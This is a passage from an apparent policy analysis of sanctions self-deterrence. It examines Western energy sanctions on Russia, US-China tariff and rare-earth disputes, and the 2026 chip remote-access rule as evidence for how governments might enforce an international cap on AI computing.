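| EU ban on liquefied gas under long-term contracts | 1 January 2027 | Pipeline gas under long-term contracts until late 2027 |

The United States stopped importing Russian oil and gas in March 2022, but it had never bought much. The decision was harder for Europe. EU leaders agreed on an oil embargo at the end of May, after Hungary insisted on an exemption for pipelines, and the ban on crude began more than nine months after the invasion. Demarais, in *Claims That Sanctions Hurt Europe More Than Russia Are Wrong*, cites a Kyiv School of Economics estimate that Russia lost $113 billion in oil export earnings over two years, mainly because of the embargo.

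Along with its embargo, the EU had planned to stop European companies from insuring tankers that carried Russian oil to other countries. European and British firms insured most of the world's tankers, so American officials feared that a lot of Russian oil would never leave port and that the world price would jump. The price cap was meant to prevent this by letting Western companies still ship and insure Russian crude for countries such as India, provided the buyer paid no more than $60 a barrel. That was well above Russia's cost of pumping the oil, so Russia would still have a reason to sell.

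The cap is unusual because governments designed the penalty around their fear of its cost. They wanted Russia to earn less from each barrel but to keep selling nearly as many. The compromise was clever but rather weak, because Russian crude was already selling for less than the $60 cap that winter, and Russia later moved much of its oil on a "shadow fleet" of old tankers that did not use Western insurance.

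The EU took longest to restrict gas. Russia's share of the EU's gas imports fell to about 19 percent by 2024, largely because Russia itself had cut deliveries. According to Caldero's *EU Russian Gas Phase-Out 2027 Explained* (2026), a complete ban is now EU law, with final deadlines in late 2027. The ban on liquefied gas under long-term contracts will start almost five years after the invasion.

Meanwhile, Europe has kept buying Russian gas. Euronews' *Russian gas imports rise despite EU phase-out* (2026) reported an increase in July. On 2 December, Euronews' *EU spends €10.2 billion on Russian Arctic gas ahead of import ban* (2026) reported that EU ports expected 17 cargoes from Russia's Yamal plant in November, up from 10 in October. Some of this is probably stockpiling before the deadline, and the war with Iran has made other fuel scarcer. The European Commission said in October that the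 ban would go ahead however the war in Ukraine ended, according to EconoTimes' *EU Says Russian Gas Phase-Out Will Stand Regardless of Ukraine War* (2026). The law does have a limited exception for emergencies.

So the graver breach will eventually end the exemption for gas if the EU keeps to its schedule. But the EU spent years finding other suppliers first, so the ban will cost it much less than it would have in 2022.

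### The German gas forecasts

Germans argued bitterly over whether Europe needed to wait that long. In a March 2022 paper, *What if? The economic effects for Germany of a stop of energy imports from Russia*, Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues estimated that an immediate stop would reduce German output by between 0.5 and 3 percent over a year. David Baqaee also worked on the later study of a break with China, which uses a similar model.

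Germany got more than half of its gas from Russia. Bachmann and colleagues assumed that if this supply stopped, other suppliers could replace part of it, leaving the country with about 30 percent less gas. If every factory needed a fixed amount of gas per unit of output, output could also fall by about 30 percent. But if some users can switch to other fuels, or import the products that need the most gas to make, the country gives up its least valuable uses of gas first. Even a very limited ability to make these substitutions reduces the loss to a few percent. The dispute was about how much Germany could substitute.

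Ministers and executives thought it had very little. Robert Habeck, the economy minister, warned of mass unemployment and poverty. Martin Brudermüller, the head of the chemicals company BASF, asked whether Germany wanted to destroy its whole economy. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that the economists were wrong and that relying on mathematical models was irresponsible. Some professional forecasts were also more pessimistic than the 3 percent. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, described a scenario in which output fell as much as 5 percent below its expected level.

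Germany never imposed the embargo, but Russia's own supply cuts came close to one. Gazprom began to reduce deliveries through Nord Stream, the main pipeline to Germany, in June 2022 and stopped them at the end of August. *The Power of Substitution* (2023), by Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, found that Germany had bought gas from other countries and reduced its own consumption by about 20 percent, with industry saving 26 percent and households 17 percent. Energy-intensive factories cut production sharply, but total industrial production fell only slightly, partly because companies imported products such as ammonia instead of making them from gas. The economy had a mild recession.

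Moll and Schularick had helped write the original forecast, so they were evaluating their own prediction. Germany was also lucky that the winter was mild and that China was buying less liquefied gas than usual because of its lockdowns. The government announced up to €200 billion in support, which protected households and firms but moved part of the bill to taxpayers. It also opened its first terminal for liquefied gas in December, faster than many people had thought possible.

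The timing also differed from that of the embargo economists had discussed in March, because Russian gas kept arriving until August and helped fill Germany's storage tanks. But the tanks were still about two-thirds full when the winter ended, which suggests Germany could have managed with less. The longer-term cost is less certain, because economists disagree about how much of Germany's very slow growth since then is due to expensive energy.

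The forecast of a few percent was still far more accurate than the warnings of collapse. Scholz's government seems to have held back partly because it overestimated the cost, and some of the loudest warnings came from companies that stood to lose much more than the country as a whole. The German case is closer to what Jervis meant by self-deterrence than most of the others here. The forecast's relative accuracy also gives a slight reason to trust the estimates for a break with China, though gas may be an easier test because a factory can often burn oil instead, while a carmaker that runs out of rare earth magnets may have no substitute.

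### Sanctions harsher than the threat

Western governments had threatened Russia with sanctions for months before the invasion, then imposed harsher ones than they had threatened. Writing for CSIS, DiPippo points out that this defies the logic of deterrence.

DiPippo gives four probable reasons. Outside the United States and Britain, some governments did not believe Russia would invade. They did not expect Ukraine to resist so well, and may have thought sanctions would only serve a lost cause. They did not foresee how outraged their own voters and politicians would be. Finally, they were reluctant to adopt sanctions that would badly hurt their own economies, especially by stopping Russian energy exports.

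Only the last of these is self-deterrence. The others are mistakes about Russia, Ukraine and the Western public, and governments that made them would have threatened too little even if sanctions had cost them nothing. But the cost of sanctions probably made governments less likely to correct these mistakes. A government that would rather not give up Russian gas has little reason to press its allies for a detailed threat against an invasion it thinks unlikely.

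Russia may have prepared for American sanctions and misjudged Europe. It had moved much of its reserves out of dollars in the years before the war, which suggests that it took American sanctions seriously. But it still held about a third in euros, and much of that was within reach of European governments. In March 2022 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that nobody forecasting Western sanctions could have imagined the freeze on Russia's reserves. Lavrov had reasons to present Russia as a victim, but a government that expected to lose the money would presumably have moved more of it. The European Council on Foreign Relations thinks Beijing might misjudge Europe in the same way over Taiwan.

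A hypothetical example shows how underestimating sanctions weakens deterrence. If Russia expected to gain 50 units from the invasion and lose 20 to sanctions, it would invade. The sanctions that followed might do it 80 units of harm. Had Russia expected that much harm, it would not have invaded, and neither side would have borne the cost of sanctions. Instead, the sanctions came too late to prevent the invasion, and both sides bore the cost.

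Nobody knows whether a stronger threat would have worked. DiPippo says only that it might have affected President Putin's thinking. Putin appears to have expected a quick victory, and may have assumed that Europe would get used to the result, as it had after Georgia and Crimea. He might also have valued control of Ukraine more than anything sanctions could take away.

A state can therefore be willing to punish a breach and still fail to deter it. Russia probably based its expectations in 2022 partly on how the West had responded in 2014. Mild responses to early breaches of an AI cap could mislead a violator in the same way. It might then commit a much graver breach, such as secretly training a very dangerous model, without realising how much more harshly other governments would respond.

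DiPippo was also sceptical that the United States and its allies would do the same to China. He noted that in 2021 China's economy was roughly ten times the size of Russia's and its banks had more than thirty times the assets. If Western leaders worried so much about inflation when punishing Russia, he argued, Beijing had reason to wonder what they would do to a far more important trading partner.

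### Why the United States punished India and not China

Russia's war budget depends on countries that still buy its oil. On 6 August 2025, President Trump ordered an extra 25 percent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. The tariff took effect on 27 August and raised the total on many goods to 50 percent. Trump imposed no such tariff on China, which bought more Russian oil than India did.

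The obvious explanation is that China could retaliate. It had restricted exports of rare earths that spring, and American manufacturers still needed them. India controlled nothing that the United States needed so urgently, though the order still spared Indian medicines and smartphones, which Americans buy in large quantities. Five days after the order on India, Trump extended a pause in the tariff dispute with China by another ninety days. Vice President JD Vance came close to admitting that the threat of retaliation mattered when an interviewer asked him about tariffs on China for buying Russian oil. He said the question was more complicated because the relationship affected many things besides Russia.

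American officials also gave other reasons for punishing India but not China. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that punishing China's refineries would raise world oil prices, because they sell on much of the fuel they make from Russian crude. Indian refineries do the same, so this can't explain the difference. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the better argument that India had increased its reliance on Russian oil far more. Russia had supplied less than 1 percent of India's oil before the war and by then supplied about 42 percent, while its share of China's oil had risen only from 13 to 16 percent. Washington could plausibly accuse India of profiting from the war. But if the aim was to reduce Russia's income, China's purchases mattered more because they were larger.

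Trade talks between India and the United States had also stalled, partly over American farm goods, and India had rejected Trump's claim to have ended its fighting with Pakistan that May. Washington may have imposed the tariff partly to get a better trade deal. It dropped the tariff in February 2026 as part of a trade deal, saying that India had agreed to stop buying Russian oil.

Two countries are too few to show which explanation is right. Fear of retaliation probably best explains why Washington spared China, but it doesn't explain why Washington punished India when it did, after tolerating its purchases for three years. The trade quarrel might explain that timing. Many Chinese goods also already faced high American tariffs for other reasons, so China wasn't getting off lightly overall.

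### Sanctions that rose and fell with fuel prices

On 22 October 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, Russia's two largest oil companies, and threatened foreign banks that handled major business for them. The Treasury said Russia had shown no serious commitment to peace. The timing was also convenient because oil cost only a little over $60 a barrel.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in 2026 disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which raised the economic cost of enforcing those sanctions. The Treasury waived sanctions on Russian oil already at sea. In April Bessent said the Treasury would not renew the waiver, but two days later it renewed it. According to WKBW's *Trump administration extends sanctions waiver for Russian oil*, an unnamed source said partner countries had asked for the extension because of fuel shortages in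 Asia.

| Date | Fuel prices | American decision |
|---|---|---|
| 22 October 2025 | Crude oil a little over $60 a barrel | Sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil |
| March to May 2026 | Russian crude peaked at about $120 during the war with Iran | Waiver for Russian oil at sea, with two extensions |
| 17 June 2026 | Russian crude below $65 | Waiver expired |
| 9 October 2026 | US diesel at $6.23 a gallon, after a record $6.52 in September | Licence for Russian diesel until April 2027 |
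| 16 October 2026 | Fuel still expensive, with elections less than three weeks away | Waiver of most of a new sanctions law |

The June expiry is especially informative because the cost of punishing Russia had fallen since March, while its conduct in Ukraine had not changed much. The Moscow Times (2026) reported that energy prices had already dropped sharply because traders expected a deal with Iran. NTD's *US Allows Waiver on Russian Seaborne Oil to Lapse* (2026) notes that Washington had twice let the waiver run out before, only to restore it within days. This time the expiry held through the summer.

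By autumn fuel was expensive again. On 9 October Trump announced that Russia would supply diesel to the United States and other markets, and wrote that lower prices for Americans were his "Greatest Priority". The Treasury then licensed sales of Russian diesel for six months. Earlier fuel licences of this kind had lasted only about thirty days (Price and Binkley, 2026, *Trump says US to get diesel from Russia, relaxing pressure on Moscow*).

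The new law's sponsors had first proposed tariffs of 500 percent on any country that bought Russian oil or gas. According to Meduza's *Trump signs Washington's long-awaited 'sanctions from hell' law against Russia* (2026), Congress reduced this to 100 percent for the five largest buyers. It also exempted countries that took less than 15 percent of Russia's gas exports and were cutting back, which would help some European allies. In August the administration had opposed an amendment that would have removed the tariffs, and the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) called them "crucial" to ending the war.

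Trump signed the law in September and waived its main penalties on 16 October, days before they were due to begin. He cited the national interest in the order, which spared both India and China. Analysts cited in The Express Tribune's *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect* (2026) said that the tariffs could have raised oil prices further just before the midterm elections. The law set a deadline of thirty days, but it let the president suspend the penalties by telling Congress that this was in the national interest, so it did little to constrain him.

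Fuel prices don't fully explain the waiver. Raufoglu reports in *Trump Waives Graham Act Sanctions On Russia Before They Take Effect* that Trump waived nearly all of the law's substantive measures, including duties on Russia's own goods, which would hardly have affected what Americans pay for diesel. Trump had been growing friendlier towards Moscow, and Meduza cites a New York Times report that the administration was considering business deals with Russia before the war ended. A president who no longer wanted to punish Russia would have waived the law even if the sanctions had cost the United States nothing. Trump may also have wanted to protect the trade truce with China, extended a few weeks earlier.

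Even so, the pattern over the whole year is hard to explain by friendliness alone. The same president imposed harsh sanctions when oil was cheap, eased them when it was expensive, and let them return when the price fell. Some forms of easing also helped Russia much less than others. In October the Treasury extended until April 2027 a licence that lets Lukoil's filling stations abroad keep operating. The Ukrainian news site h.ua (2026) reports that the licence covers about 2,000 stations, including some 200 in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, but still forbids sending money to Russia. The diesel licence, by contrast, lets Russia earn money from new sales.

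The war with Iran suggests that unrelated events can double the cost of penalizing a breach of AI limits, a risk that an estimate of trade between two countries would miss. China could not plan on a war in the Gulf, but if it wanted to exceed a computing cap, it could wait for a year when Washington was already struggling with high prices or a shortage of some Chinese product.

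## The United States and China since 2025: whether retaliation stops the punisher

When European governments considered punishing Russia, they worried most about losing the energy they bought from it. Since 2025, US officials have worried most that China would respond to punishment by withholding minerals.

The dispute began when President Trump imposed tariffs over trade, not because China had broken an agreed limit. It is still useful evidence for AI limits because both governments repeatedly imposed new measures and then withdrew some of them, which gives some idea of what each feared.

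### Three rounds in 2025

| Round | New American measures | New Chinese measures | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to mid-May | Tariffs that reached 145% | Tariffs that reached 125%; licences for exporting seven heavy rare earths | Both cut tariffs after talks in Geneva; China kept the licences |
| Mid-May to June | Guidance against using Huawei's AI chips; limits on exports of chip-design software, ethane and jet engines | Near halt in rare earth exports | After talks in London, the US lifted the new export limits and China promised faster licences |
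| September to October | Affiliates rule; threat of a further 100% tariff | Controls on foreign goods that contain Chinese rare earths | Trade truce of 30 October, which suspended the new controls for a year |

The Geneva deal of 12 May began to fail almost immediately. According to CSIS's *London Calling*, American officials thought China had agreed to remove its rare earth controls. China replied that the controls dealt with military uses of the minerals and didn't violate the deal. It was also angry about the American guidance on Huawei, whose chips compete with Nvidia's.

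CSIS says that China then stopped rare earth exports entirely, but customs data reported by S&P Global show that it exported 1,239 tonnes of rare earth magnets in May, 74 percent less than a year earlier. Both accounts could be right if China held back the seven controlled metals but kept exporting magnets made without them.

In London, Washington gave up controls in exchange for Beijing's promise to process licences faster. The deal also covered the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to stay within American limits. Washington had stopped its sale to China in April, and CSIS lists the return of licensed sales among the June concessions. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July that the chip was part of the deal over magnets. But Washington also had other reasons to change its mind, since Nvidia had lobbied hard for the sales and in August the government arranged to take 15 percent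 of the revenue. Beijing soon discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H20, which suggests it hadn't needed this concession very badly.

The third round started with the affiliates rule. Until then, a company on an American blacklist could often buy through a subsidiary that wasn't listed. Morrison Foerster's *United States and China Reach Trade Agreement* explains that the new rule extended the licence requirements to such affiliates. Bloomberg Government's *US Delays 50% Sanctions Rule for China’s Rare-Earth Reprieve* (2025) says it would have greatly increased the number of Chinese companies under restrictions. On 9 October, about two weeks after Washington issued the rule, China claimed authority over goods made in other countries with Chinese rare earths, much as the United States had done over Dutch chipmaking machines.

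The truce suspended both sets of rules and removed the threat of a 100 percent tariff. Lowenkron (2025) reported in *China to suspend some rare earth curbs, probes on U.S. chip firms* that Washington also halved a tariff it had imposed over fentanyl trafficking, and that China agreed to buy American soybeans again. The White House said China would issue general licences for rare earths and several other minerals. The law firm Pillsbury noted that China had left the legal framework for its October controls in place, so it could bring them back quickly.

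In all three rounds, Washington withdrew or suspended something after China restricted minerals. The first round is the weakest evidence that minerals were the reason, because tariffs above 100 percent had nearly stopped ordinary trade and American importers urgently wanted relief. The second is stronger evidence, because the two governments openly exchanged controls for licences, but CSIS thinks Washington had imposed those controls only to bargain with, in which case withdrawing them conceded little. Chinese retaliation was effective against new measures, but Washington kept its older controls on the most advanced chips throughout.

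### Why the minerals hurt so quickly

China's market share rises at each step from the mine to the magnet. The International Energy Agency's *Rare earth elements have rapidly moved to the forefront* estimates that in 2024 China mined 60 percent of the world's rare earths used in magnets, refined 91 percent of them, and made 94 percent of the strongest magnets. In 2005 it made only about half of those magnets. A country with its own mine can therefore still depend on China for the finished magnets.

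China's controls of 4 April 2025 covered magnets as well as metals, and some carmakers ran short within weeks. Ford stopped making the Explorer in Chicago for a week in May. According to Fortune (2025), Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said in June that its magnet supply was "hand-to-mouth" and that China was approving Ford's applications one at a time.

Argus Media's *Ford pauses production at Chicago plant* reported that Ford's shutdown brought forward a week of planned downtime, so the company may not have lost much output over the year. As early as 7 May, a congressman from neighbouring Indiana blamed the shutdown on a shortage of minerals used in brakes. That was before exports nearly halted, so slow licensing alone seems to have been enough to cause trouble. The April controls also forced some other carmakers to cut or suspend production, according to IEA's *Supply concentration,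 export restrictions and declining investment*.

These magnets move parts of a car such as the windscreen wipers and seats. They cost very little, but a shortage of them can delay production of the whole car, as the wire connectors delayed Boeing's aircraft.

China exported 5,952 tonnes of magnets in December 2025, almost five times as much as in May. That total doesn't show whether American buyers were getting the heavy rare earths they needed, and the White House was still complaining about shipments in September 2026.

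New suppliers are appearing, but slowly. In August 2026, BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, put China's share of refining for magnet rare earths at 84 percent, down from more than 90 percent in earlier years. The IEA warns that planned refineries outside the dominant suppliers lag behind planned mines, and that planned magnet factories lag further still. Through 2035, those factories could use only about a third of the mines' expected output. The United States is therefore becoming less vulnerable, but it will probably stay vulnerable for years. This gives it a reason to postpone any dispute with China until its new suppliers are ready.

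### Punishments that Washington withheld

American officials gave almost exactly that reason for the clearest case of withheld punishment. The case was Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign linked to China that broke into American telephone companies over several years. The hackers also reached the network of one state's Army National Guard and reportedly the phones of Trump and Vice President Vance.

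In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that the administration had planned to sanction China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian spy agency, but halted the plan to protect the truce. The newspaper's sources also said there would be no major new export controls on China. Reuters said in an article carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, that it could not immediately verify the report. A Treasury spokesperson declined to comment.

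Firstpost's *US halts plans to sanction China's spy agency* (2025) reports that several people told the Financial Times the aim of China policy was now "stability" until the United States had reduced China's dominance in rare earths. Officials also said that Trump did not want to endanger a visit to Beijing planned for April. The White House had assigned Stephen Miller, its deputy chief of staff, to make sure that no department threatened the truce.

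This case is unusually informative because the Ministry of State Security sells hardly anything to Americans. Sanctions on it would have disrupted almost no trade for American companies, so nearly all of the harm to weigh in the condition for punishing set out earlier would have come from retaliation. Doubt about who was responsible can't explain the decision either, because the outgoing Biden administration had sanctioned a Chinese company over the same hacking in January 2025. The Trump administration had already planned sanctions and would probably have imposed them if they had carried no risk for the truce.

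But the gain would also have been small. Sanctions seldom stop a spy agency from spying, and the United States spies on China as well. A government might drop such a penalty over a modest risk, yet accept the same risk for something it wanted more. Matt Pearl of CSIS told Axios, in *How China is shackling Trump's cyber agenda*, that earlier administrations had also softened their approach to China during economic talks. Pearl added that the United States could still respond with indictments, visa restrictions and cyberattacks.

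According to a Reuters report in The Standard early in 2026, the administration had also shelved a ban on China Telecom's American operations and limits on Chinese equipment in American data centres. It had put on hold bans on Chinese electric lorries and buses and on home routers from TP-Link, a company with Chinese origins. After the truce, officials told the Commerce Department office that handles threats from foreign technology to "focus on Iran and Russia", although Iran poses a much smaller threat of this kind than China.

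These measures were mostly precautions rather than punishments. They would have kept Chinese companies away from sensitive American networks, so the United States gave up some protection by shelving them. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, complained that the United States was letting China gain new leverage over data centres and telecoms while trying to escape China's leverage over minerals.

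Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, thought China's willingness to restrict rare earths "ties the president's hands". But Reuters reported that a senior Commerce official had been delaying the measures for much of 2025, before there was any truce to protect. TP-Link had suggested ways to address the security concerns without a ban. Fear of retaliation probably ended some proposals that were already in difficulty.

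The change was still large. The United States had added 264 Chinese companies to its main export blacklist in 2024, and by early 2026, according to CSIS, it had effectively paused every export control action that might affect China. CNAS's *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (2026) calls the pause a "quiet sea change" and describes a way around it. The Commerce Department withdrew a plan to restrict Chinese drones, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), a telecoms regulator at least partly independent of the president, restricted drones from every foreign country. CNAS suggests that the FCC may have avoided naming China to avoid provoking it.

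### An ally's case: Nexperia

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech, makes simple, cheap chips, many of them for cars. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took the power to block the company's major decisions, because it feared that Nexperia's technology and production would move to China. The United States had just issued the affiliates rule, which would have covered Nexperia because Wingtech was on the American blacklist.

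On 4 October China barred Nexperia's Chinese factories from exporting. Those factories do the final assembly of most Nexperia chips, so carmakers in several countries soon faced shortages, and Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico. Lowenkron reported that after the October truce, the White House announced that China would let shipments resume. On 19 November the Dutch government suspended its order and called the suspension a gesture of goodwill.

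Self-deterrence did not stop the Dutch from acting. They seem to have discovered the cost only afterward, as the United States did with Rusal. China had begun to allow exports again before the Dutch suspended the order, so the suspension was not simply a surrender. A Dutch court had separately suspended Nexperia's Chinese chief executive, and the government's decision did not reverse that.

How the shortage ended may matter more to allied governments. China's promise to release the chips appeared in an American account of a deal between Trump and Xi. An ally that helps enforce an AI cap could likewise suffer retaliation and then have to wait for Washington and Beijing to settle the dispute. The Netherlands would be an obvious target because it makes the most advanced chipmaking machines.

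### What Washington did anyway in 2026

Trump's visit to Beijing took place in May. From June onwards, Washington took a series of measures against Chinese companies despite the truce.

| Date in 2026 | American measure | Chinese response |
|---|---|---|
| Early June | Commerce Department moved to close gaps in its chip controls | Verbal protest |
| June | Pentagon added dozens of companies, including Alibaba and Baidu, to its list of firms that it says aid China's military | On 22 June, export controls on 10 American companies and a ban on government purchases from 46 |
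| July | FCC banned imports of Chinese drones; 43 Chinese companies added to a forced-labour list | On 5 August, reviews of drone exports and a ban on dealings with six American entities |
| 19 October | State Department sanctioned five companies over stolen AI secrets | Verbal protest and a promise of unspecified measures |
| 16 November | Commerce Department restricted remote access to AI chips | Warning of countermeasures |

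China chose responses that did very little harm to its own economy. Kok (2026) explains in *China moves against US rare earth, defence firms in 'calibrated' response* that American law already barred many of the American arms companies on China's procurement list from selling weapons to China. The ten companies under export controls didn't buy much from China, and Beijing left out Nvidia and the other big chipmakers. This fits Nephew's earlier finding that China prefers penalties that spare its own firms.

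China still used its choice of targets to remind Washington that even US substitutes for Chinese minerals might need something from China. Two of the ten companies were MP Materials, which runs the only active rare earth mine in the United States, and USA Rare Earth, which is developing another. The US government owns shares in both.

The August response also looked harsher than it was. China required case-by-case reviews of drone and drone-part exports shortly after the United States had stopped importing Chinese drones, so it had little trade in finished drones left to lose. The reviews could still hurt American manufacturers that need Chinese parts. *China announces countermeasures against Washington, including controls on drone exports* (Wu and Leung, 2026) reported that the Commerce Ministry emphasised its own restraint. According to *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained*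 (Global Times, 2026), the ministry was especially annoyed that the forced-labour listings came one day after a call between the two countries' chief trade negotiators.

The same article lists FCC restrictions on Chinese routers and telecoms companies, subjects on which the Commerce Department had held back. One part of the American government sometimes acted where another had restrained itself. An AI agreement would face the same problem, because a White House promise of either restraint or punishment doesn't fully bind an independent regulator.

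Of these cases, the October sanctions come closest to punishing a breach of AI limits. They targeted a start-up founded by Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets, along with companies linked to an incubator that had invested in it. According to an Associated Press report, *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026), Ding had claimed that the start-up could copy Google's AI infrastructure. The United States punished these few small companies over AI secrets ten months after it reportedly spared a spy agency that had broken into its telephone network. Sanctions on a start-up were unlikely to provoke much retaliation.

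### The chip rule of November 2026

The rule on remote access was much more serious. Chinese companies that can't buy the best American chips have been renting time on them in data centres abroad. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026).

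The Commerce Department published the rule on 16 November, and it took effect on the 19th, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out its main terms. A seller needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. One Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of them reach the threshold. Training a leading model may take more than ten times as many. A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by splitting a training run between sites, because data centres that work as a unit are counted together.

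Data centres that already serve Chinese customers on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face unspecified export restrictions. The rule also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, where Washington sees a high risk of diversion to China. It largely exempts American-owned buyers in those five countries, which protects some of the American companies that would otherwise have lost the most.

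How much the rule hurts China will depend on how officials handle applications. The Russian state agency Sputnik (2026) reported that officials would review applications case by case, which is milder than a presumption of refusal. China could still buy H200s directly under licence after the rule took effect.

In announcing the rule, BIS (2026), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, described the text as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Commerce Department may have been distancing itself from the decision. But Bessent, who negotiated much of the truce, leads the Treasury, so the people who restricted the chips knew what they were risking.

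The rule is good evidence that the United States will sometimes risk retaliation to restrict AI chips. But it is a constraining sanction, and Washington named no concession that would lift it, so it gives little reason to think that threatening such restrictions would make China respect a cap.

### Why Washington held back and then acted

Besides fear of retaliation, the administration's desire to sell chips may explain the pause. Days after the Salt Typhoon report, Trump allowed exports of the H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue. An administration that expected money and influence from chip sales would have had less interest in restricting them even if China had no rare earths. This is a good explanation for the decisions on the H20 and H200, but it doesn't explain why Washington spared a spy agency or shelved a ban on Chinese buses.

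Summit diplomacy explains more, but it was probably not the main restraint. Trump wanted a successful visit to Beijing, and Washington took tougher measures soon after it, even though Xi was due in Washington in September and the two leaders were to meet again in November. If upcoming summits had mattered most, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security would presumably have waited, and the chip rule would not have taken effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

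Domestic politics probably helps explain that timing. According to the Straits Times article, the rule followed the Republican defeat in the midterm elections and a scandal over alleged Chinese influence at Nvidia, both of which strengthened officials and politicians who wanted a harder line. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had resigned over the scandal and returned with Trump's support a week after the rule appeared. Trump's own preference for selling chips seems not to have changed much.

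Fear of retaliation is still the best explanation for the Salt Typhoon decision, because the sanction would not have reduced trade and officials reportedly named rare earths as the reason. But that fear can't fully explain 2026, when the United States acted even though China's control of rare earths was only slightly weaker in November than it had been a year earlier.

Either the expected gain had risen or the expected retaliation had fallen, and both are plausible. Blocking overseas rentals was worth more because they had become an important source of computing power for China. China had also responded to actions by the Pentagon and the FCC with mild measures, so American officials may have concluded that it wouldn't cut off rare earths over one more rule. This is a guess, since no official has said so publicly.

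Fearing retaliation, the United States dropped a symbolic sanction, but it then imposed a severe one, the chip rule. The symbolic sanction would have done little except signal disapproval, while the chip rule gave the United States something it wanted even if China never conceded anything. Retaliation seems to have stopped the penalties that Washington valued least, which were not always the mildest.

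### Whether China deterred itself in November

In November the roles were reversed, and China had to decide whether to punish the United States over a rule restricting remote access to advanced semiconductors. On 17 November, China's Commerce Ministry said it would take countermeasures if Washington were to "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "typical economic coercion", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The rule took effect two days later.

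In December 2024, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chips and military equipment. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium. After the truce, it suspended the ban for a year, until 27 November 2026. It could have retaliated by letting the suspension lapse, but it extended the suspension on 24 November. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing aircraft, Boeing's largest order from a Chinese airline since 2017.

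Reports differ on how long the extension lasts. The Straits Times article says it aligns the minerals with parts of the truce that expire on 10 January, but the ministry's own dates, in Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), run from 28 November to 27 January 2027. The confusion probably comes from a separate pause on the October 2025 rare earth controls. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026) reports that this pause ends on 10 January. China never suspended its ban on selling such goods to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

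China would have lost few sales by letting the ban return, but it could have lost the truce, along with the tariff relief and the talks, agreed in September, about cutting tariffs on $30 billion worth of goods. The United States was also close to finishing an investigation into Chinese overcapacity that could lead to new tariffs. Xi also had reason to want calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027, which is expected to give him a fourth term. These incentives make self-deterrence likely, but they do not prove that officials would otherwise have retaliated.

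A comparison with Japan supports the idea. CSIS reports that China imposed export controls on Japan in January 2026 and that its rare earth shipments there fell by 78 percent in the first two months. Beijing was clearly willing to restrict minerals to punish another country that year, and it did so to one that could do it less harm in return, much as Washington imposed its tariff over Russian oil on India and not on China. But the quarrel with Japan was about Taiwan, which matters more to Beijing than rented chips do, so the threat of retaliation may not entirely explain why Beijing treated Japan differently.

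Chinese experts describe the decision as patience. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry's institute, told The Straits Times that China might still act but was waiting while the United States "tries to decide what they want to do". Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai said Beijing was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce and still had a "re-escalation switch". Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, thought China had probably planned the extension before Huang returned to Nvidia, but may have announced it early as a friendly message to Trump.

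Waiting to see how much harm a rule will do is different from self-deterrence. Beijing couldn't know in November how many licences Washington would refuse, and retaliating at once might have made refusals more likely. But Zhou and Zhao had good reason to describe restraint as a choice, since few governments like to admit that retaliating would hurt them too much. Beijing probably had both motives, and uncertainty about licences gave it a respectable reason to put off an expensive decision.

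The decision may have weakened China's threats a little. The United States went ahead two days after a warning, and China then extended a concession. China had not retaliated by 25 November, and there are no later reports that it has.

The next few months will provide better evidence. The minerals suspension ends on 27 January, three weeks before existing data centres must have their licences, so Beijing may have to decide again whether to extend it before it knows how strictly Washington will apply the rule. If Beijing extends the suspension again after Washington has begun to refuse licences, patience will be a much less convincing explanation for its restraint.

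## China's breaches of missile, nuclear and wildlife rules in the 1990s

Three times in the mid-1990s, the United States concluded that China or a Chinese state company had broken an international rule, and had to choose a penalty. Two of the breaches were sales to Pakistan, one of missile parts and the other of nuclear equipment. The third was China's failure to stop a trade in rhinoceros horn and tiger bone. A data centre that exceeds an AI cap would be much more like these cases than like an invasion. The breaches were technical, some of the evidence was secret, and nobody died as a direct result. The United States also depended on China far less than it does now, so punishing China should have been easier.

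### Missile parts for Pakistan

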